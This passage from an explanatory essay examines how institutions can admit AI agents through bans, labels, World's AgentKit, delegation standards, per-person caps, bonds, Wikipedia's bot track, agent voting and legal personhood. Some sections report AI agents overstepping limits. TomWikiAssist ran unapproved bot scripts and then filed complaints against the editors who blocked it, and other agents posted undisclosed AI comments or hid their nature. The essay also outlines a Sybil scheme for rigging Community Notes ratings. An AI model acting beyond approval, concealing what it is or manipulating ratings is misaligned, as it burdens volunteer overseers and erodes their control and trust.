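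The argument against separating work from power is that communities need people to succeed their current maintainers. Some projects have gone further and stopped accepting code from the general public. OpenAI accepts outside code for its coding agent Codex only by invitation, and the developers of the Ladybird web browser no longer accept public pull requests. Both still welcome bug reports and technical discussion. Robles and German explain that maintainers with agents can often write a change with less effort than it takes to review a stranger's. But existing members then choose who gets in, and people tend to choose others like themselves. Users who need a neglected feature can no longer make it more likely to be added by building it. A project run by a single maintainer with good agents may also look healthy until that maintainer leaves and nobody knows how to take over.

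A contributor's work should therefore still count when a community chooses its maintainers, since it is good evidence of skill and gives newcomers a way in. It should make the contributor a candidate. Existing maintainers should then get to know the candidate and grant limited powers that others can check and withdraw. Small projects will struggle to do this. Collin wanted Jia Tan's help because he was the only maintainer, which also meant that no second maintainer could check Jia Tan's work.

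## How should institutions treat agents that want to take part?

Institutions can let agents take part without giving them power. For example, a software project can merge an agent's patches but choose its maintainers from people the current maintainers know. Some institutions refuse agents altogether, and many admit them on conditions. A few people want agents to vote on their owners' behalf or hold legal rights.

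### Keeping agents out

An institution can ban agents and block visitors that look automated. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that many websites already do this because they can't tell a customer's assistant from a network of bots. Such bans most hurt customers whose assistants can't book a table and the restaurants that would have served them.

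A ban tends to exclude the agents that disclose what they are. ChangeMyView prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the Zurich accounts still posted there for about four months. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can offer one interface to people and another to agents, but it can't stop an undeclared agent from using the human one. CAPTCHAs are becoming less effective because capable agents can solve them.

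A personhood check at sign-up is harder to get past. Snow mentions reports that OpenAI was considering a social network that would use biometrics to keep bots out. But a member could pass the check and then let an agent write the posts, so a ban on agents is easiest to enforce where people have to turn up in person.

### Requiring a label

Labelling agents lets whoever deals with them decide how to treat them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. Reid and colleagues describe how the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. On the open web, operators can add a similar marker to each request their agents send, but nobody can force operators to do this.

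Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems for dealing directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A California law from 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An agent that builds a record on GitHub without disclosing that it is an AI would probably fall outside the California law if it isn't selling anything.

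Most of the burden of labelling falls on honest operators. If maintainers reject labelled patches more readily, operators have a reason to leave the label off, and the rule then disadvantages only those who follow it. Labels also don't show how many people are behind a set of submissions. In a public consultation, 10,000 labelled comments could come from the assistants of 10,000 residents or from one operator.

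### Admitting agents on behalf of a verified person

World launched AgentKit in March 2026 to let people with a World ID vouch for their agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* says these agents can prove that a unique person stands behind them without revealing who. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how this works at Exa, a search service that accepts payments from agents. Suppose Maya has had her irises scanned and wants her agent to use Exa.

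1. Maya registers the agent's wallet, which is its account on a blockchain. She approves this in World's app, and the wallet goes into a registry called AgentBook next to an anonymous identifier for her.
2. The agent sends Exa a search request. Exa replies with a price and a challenge, which is a short message for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's secret key and sends the request again.
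4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Maya's identifier. If she has free requests left that month, Exa answers without charge. If not, the agent can pay.

Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes a similar check at the company, which runs web browsers for agents. The signed message includes the address the agent is trying to reach and expires quickly, so someone who intercepts it can't reuse it later.

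The proof shows that whoever sent the request controls a wallet that a verified person once registered. In *World launches AgentKit to verify humans behind AI shopping agents*, Çıtak (2026) reports that Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity compares this to giving the agent power of attorney. The comparison overstates what the proof shows, because a power of attorney normally sets out what the holder may do, while the AgentBook entry that Exa and Browserbase describe only connects a wallet to a person. The entry doesn't show that Maya approved this purchase, set a spending limit or knows that the agent is still running.

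A signed challenge also doesn't show who is using the key, since a thief with a copy could sign it too. Someone who rents out their World ID could register an operator's wallets. Worldcoin's instructions call for registering each wallet only once, so the operator might not need that person again, whereas Idena's operators had to bring their hired people back every few weeks.

Sada accepts that the badge doesn't guarantee good conduct, and says websites can still block users they suspect of bad faith. AgentKit makes blocking more effective because blocking Maya's identifier shuts out all her registered agents at once. She can't replace a banned agent with a copy under a new wallet.

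That convenience could reduce her privacy. World ID normally gives each service a different code for her, but AgentBook is a registry on a blockchain. If every service that looks up one of her wallets there finds the same identifier, two services could compare records and recognise her agents, though they still wouldn't know her name.

So far, people without a World ID lose little. Browserbase gives their agents an ordinary browser instead of one that bot-blocking companies recognise, and Exa lets them pay. If many services made the proof compulsory, only people whom World has verified could send agents to them. Axios reported in April that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. World keeps adding uses, and Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the tools World offered banks in October include agent verification.

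### Showing what the agent may do

The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action in question. AgentKit meets only part of this standard, since it connects the agent to a person but doesn't cover permissions.

Permissions get complicated once agents delegate to other agents. Suppose Maya lets her agent spend up to $200 on train tickets before Friday, and it passes the booking to a specialist agent. Maya should be able to give her agent only part of her own authority, her agent should be able to give the specialist even less, and cancelling the permission should stop both agents. A specification from the Decentralized Identity Foundation lists these among seven features of everyday sharing that online systems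 don't fully support. Another is that each person who delegates can name who is responsible.

Several groups are developing standards for identifying agents and recording who authorised them, but none is settled. In March 2026 the identity company Vouched donated a framework now called KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* explains that it adds identity and delegation to MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to tools. The foundation has since extended it to other agent protocols, according to *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Beyer (2026), in *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, proposed a design that records which person authorised an agent and how far its authority extends. It was one person's draft for the internet's main standards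 body, due to expire on 3 October. On Ethereum, *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents were final, though developers often use drafts in live products.

Reid and colleagues see the lack of an issuer as a bigger obstacle than the lack of credential formats. Websites had a similar problem with encryption certificates until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer, made them nearly universal. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to serve anyone else's, and an agent run at home has no obvious issuer. Cancelling a credential is also difficult without a central provider. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits an agent that runs for an hour much better than one that runs for a year.

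### Capping each person instead of each agent

Once a service knows which agents belong to the same person, it can give them one shared allowance. Exa, for example, offers each verified person 100 free requests a month for each of two kinds of request, or 200 in total. All of that person's agents draw on the same allowance, so running more agents doesn't increase it.

World tested a stricter cap in June by selling 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. All 500 hats sold, and running extra agents didn't entitle anyone to a second hat.

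These caps protect things of little value. If a free request is worth one cent, a second identity brings in at most $2 a month at Exa, so a $30 credential would take 15 months to pay for itself. If the same cap applied to concert tickets that resell for $300 above their price, people would have a reason to recruit relatives to get more tickets. Caps also limit people with good reasons to run many agents, although Exa lets them pay for more requests.

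Reid and colleagues apply the idea to agents in general. Their framework sorts deployments by who governs them. A company may run every agent itself, several organisations may share agreed rules, or agents may meet strangers on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. They advise organisations to treat every unknown agent on the open internet as a possible adversary. An organisation can limit its own agents to narrow tasks, or join shared systems for identity and reputation and deal mainly with others who use them.

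The framework lists three suggested controls against Sybil attacks in that setting, though it makes no policy recommendations. Each person would have at most one root credential, and every agent would carry a visible link to the person behind it. As a backup, software would look for groups of accounts that behave alike. If one person owned identities A, B, C and D, and the first three all praised D, a reputation system could detect the shared owner and ignore the praise.

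The per-person allowance is harder to apply to companies. A firm might need a thousand agents, and if they all trace back to its director, the director uses up a personal allowance on company business. If each employee registers some instead, the firm gets as many allowances as it has staff. Companies would need their own limit, tied to a business register, but people who can found companies cheaply could then get more agents by founding more companies.

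Visible links also expose honest users. A shop's rivals could see which purchasing agents belong to it and guess its plans. Separate codes for each site would hide these links, as they do for people, but a reputation system that combines reviews from several sites could no longer detect that A, B, C and D share an owner.

### Taking a deposit

A bond lets an institution admit an agent without knowing anything about the person behind it. Ethereum, for example, requires anyone who wants to run the software that confirms its transactions to deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, but doesn't check whether the depositor is a person, a company or an agent. Depositors lose part of the bond if their software signs two conflicting statements.

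This works unusually well because the two signatures prove the offence without a judge. A complaint about careless bookkeeping needs a judge, and a dishonest client could invent such a complaint to collect the deposit. *Toward Web 4.0* describes one proposal, ERC-8033, in which a council of agents with money at stake answers a question. Each agent commits to its answer before seeing the others', so none can copy the majority. But agents running on the same model may independently make the same mistake, and the council would then agree on a wrong answer.

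Like an entry fee, a bond is hardest on honest people with little money. If power grows with the size of the deposit, a bond also gives richer participants more influence. Ethereum works this way when confirming transactions, but a community that wants each person to have one vote can't.

### A separate track with limited powers

Wikipedia has admitted automated editors for years through a process that focuses on the operator and the task. Its bot policy requires an operator to show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste resources and performs only tasks that editors have agreed on. Volunteers discuss each request, usually order a short trial and then approve or reject it. Approval covers only the stated task, whereas a person approved through Vouch can submit any code they like.

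The human operator's record matters more than the bot's. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* says that volunteers close some requests to run a bot early because the operator lacks experience with the encyclopedia, and that they expect more of bot operators than of people in most other roles. The record therefore stays with the operator when the bot's software changes.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors indefinitely blocked an AI agent's account, TomWikiAssist, for running unapproved bot scripts. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent had written several articles, including ones on constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two methods of making AI safer. It immediately admitted to being an AI when an editor asked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog that it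 had not sought approval. It also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

Later that month Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written text for everyone. Editors may use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rules, worried about agents that can run "24 hours per day". Volunteers have to check the agents' output in their spare time, so an agent that skips the procedure leaves them with more work.

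TomWikiAssist was an easy case because it was open about being an agent. According to ForkLog, Lebleu, who also blocked it, said that other agents have reasons to hide. Editors would never apply the bot policy to an agent that edits from an ordinary account at a human pace. A separate track therefore attracts honest operators only if it gives them something that hiding doesn't. For example, agents that publish a profile for Shopify, whose software runs online shops, to verify can reach higher trust tiers with wider access, including the ability to complete a purchase directly.

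X's Community Notes lets AI writers earn standing from people. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes. In July 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, but not rate them. The systems gain or lose the ability to write notes depending on how helpful people find their notes.

X doesn't simply count the helpful ratings. In its basic published method, the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n* is

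*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is high when the note suits the user's viewpoint. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once these are accounted for. If everyone on the left praises a note and everyone on the right rejects it, the viewpoint term accounts for the ratings, so *i*ₙ stays low and X doesn't show the note. If both sides praise it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings and *i*ₙ rises. An AI writer therefore gains nothing by appealing to only one side, even with a thousand copies, and it can't rate its own notes.

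If AI writers propose ten times as many notes, raters must read far more or each note will get fewer ratings. The ratings can also be manipulated, because X requires a phone number from raters but no proof that each is a separate person. An operator could run agents as ordinary raters, give some of them left-wing rating histories and others right-wing ones, and have both groups rate the same note helpful. Honest raters can also agree on a persuasive note that is wrong.

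### Letting agents vote for people

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who helped devise soulbound tokens and quadratic funding, proposed in February 2026 that people let personal AI agents vote on their behalf. Blockchain organisations ask their members to decide more questions than anyone has time to study, and most members ignore the votes or hand their voting power to a few delegates. Each member's agent would infer the member's views from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, and would ask the member about important questions when it was unsure.

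Agents get no votes of their own in this scheme, so a member with fifty agents still has one vote if the organisation knows who its members are. The scheme could also make votes harder to capture. If only 100 of 1,000 members vote, 51 votes are enough to win. If agents also vote on behalf of another 600 members, winning takes 351.

The extra votes protect the organisation only if they are independent. Suppose 400 of those agents run on the same model, and somebody words a proposal so that this model misreads it. The proposal gets 400 votes and passes. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary in a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Idena gave each pool a single vote, but giving a single vote to everyone who uses the same model would be much harsher, since those people may want different things.

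Letting an agent cast a member's vote also makes the vote easier to sell. A buyer who pays a person to vote a certain way has to trust them, but if the buyer can inspect an agent's instructions, they know how it will vote. An organisation would need to keep both the instructions and the ballot secret from buyers, even when the member wants to reveal them.

Some people argue that members should vote themselves, even if an agent could predict their choice. Voting partly involves hearing arguments and changing one's mind, and last year's messages can't show how someone would respond to an argument they haven't heard. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger, in which each transfer of judgement to an agent looks reasonable and well controlled while people gradually lose the ability to direct their own lives. They add that market forces do little to prevent this, because the loss isn't financial.

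This objection is convincing for electing a government or changing an organisation's constitution. It is weaker for a vote on one of forty small grants in a month, when the member realistically wouldn't vote otherwise. An agent could explain each question and draft a vote for the member to confirm, but people who have to confirm forty drafts will probably stop reading them.

### Who answers for an agent, and could it answer for itself?

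Courts and legislators have so far put responsibility on the people and companies behind AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability law that treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker.

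These rules help only if the victim can find somebody to sue. Scott Shambaugh never learned the name of the person who ran the agent that attacked him. An agent may also keep running after its operator loses interest, or somebody may set up an agent to act on its own behalf. Reid and colleagues note that the question of legal personhood arises in exactly these cases, where no accountable principal exists, and leave it to lawyers and legislators.

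In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They think advanced AI systems with their own goals would otherwise have little reason to cooperate with people who can switch them off or take whatever they produce. With these rights, the systems would gain more from continued trade than from conflict. Like deterrence through reputation, this incentive works only for AI systems with lasting goals.

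Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue against making AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They warn that people could use these systems to escape their own liabilities, and that anyone the systems harmed might have no effective remedy. For example, an operator could put a risky business in the name of an agent that owns $300. A client who loses $5,000 could then recover at most $300, while the operator keeps the earlier profits. Companies already create this problem, but they have directors a court can question and punish. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

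The case against recognising agents' standing is stronger for today's agents, which meet few of the eight preconditions for reputation. If each agent had a right, an operator could multiply that right by copying the agent. That might be tolerable for a right to own property, since two copies have to share the same money, but a right to vote would let whoever could afford the most computing decide elections. Institutions can also learn from an agent without recognising its standing. Wikipedia's editors could read TomWikiAssist's complaint and correct a mistake it pointed out, just as a maintainer can accept a good patch.

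### Choosing by what is at stake

An institution can be more open to agents when it can check what an agent does before relying on it, or undo the result afterwards. It needs to know how many people are involved mainly when it counts them or divides something among them.

| What the agent wants | Reasonable conditions | Who bears the cost | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To submit work for review | A label and a cap on open submissions per person | Reviewers, and newcomers who share their limited time | Reviewers miss a subtle flaw or can't keep up |
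| To buy or sell | Payment in advance from buyers, and escrow or a bond from sellers | Honest sellers whose money is tied up | The fraud is worth more than the bond, or nobody notices it in time |
| To act without review | A known operator with a record, permission for one task, and a quick way to stop the agent | Operators who wait for approval, and whoever supervises them | A patient attacker earns approval, or a thief takes over an approved account |
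| To vote | One vote per verified person, which an agent may cast only on its owner's behalf | People without a credential | Operators hire people, or many agents share one model's mistakes |

An agent's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. A shop may start by letting an agent draft refunds for an employee to approve. If the employee approves every draft for three months without reading it, the agent is acting without review, and the shop should apply the conditions it would set for an unreviewed agent.
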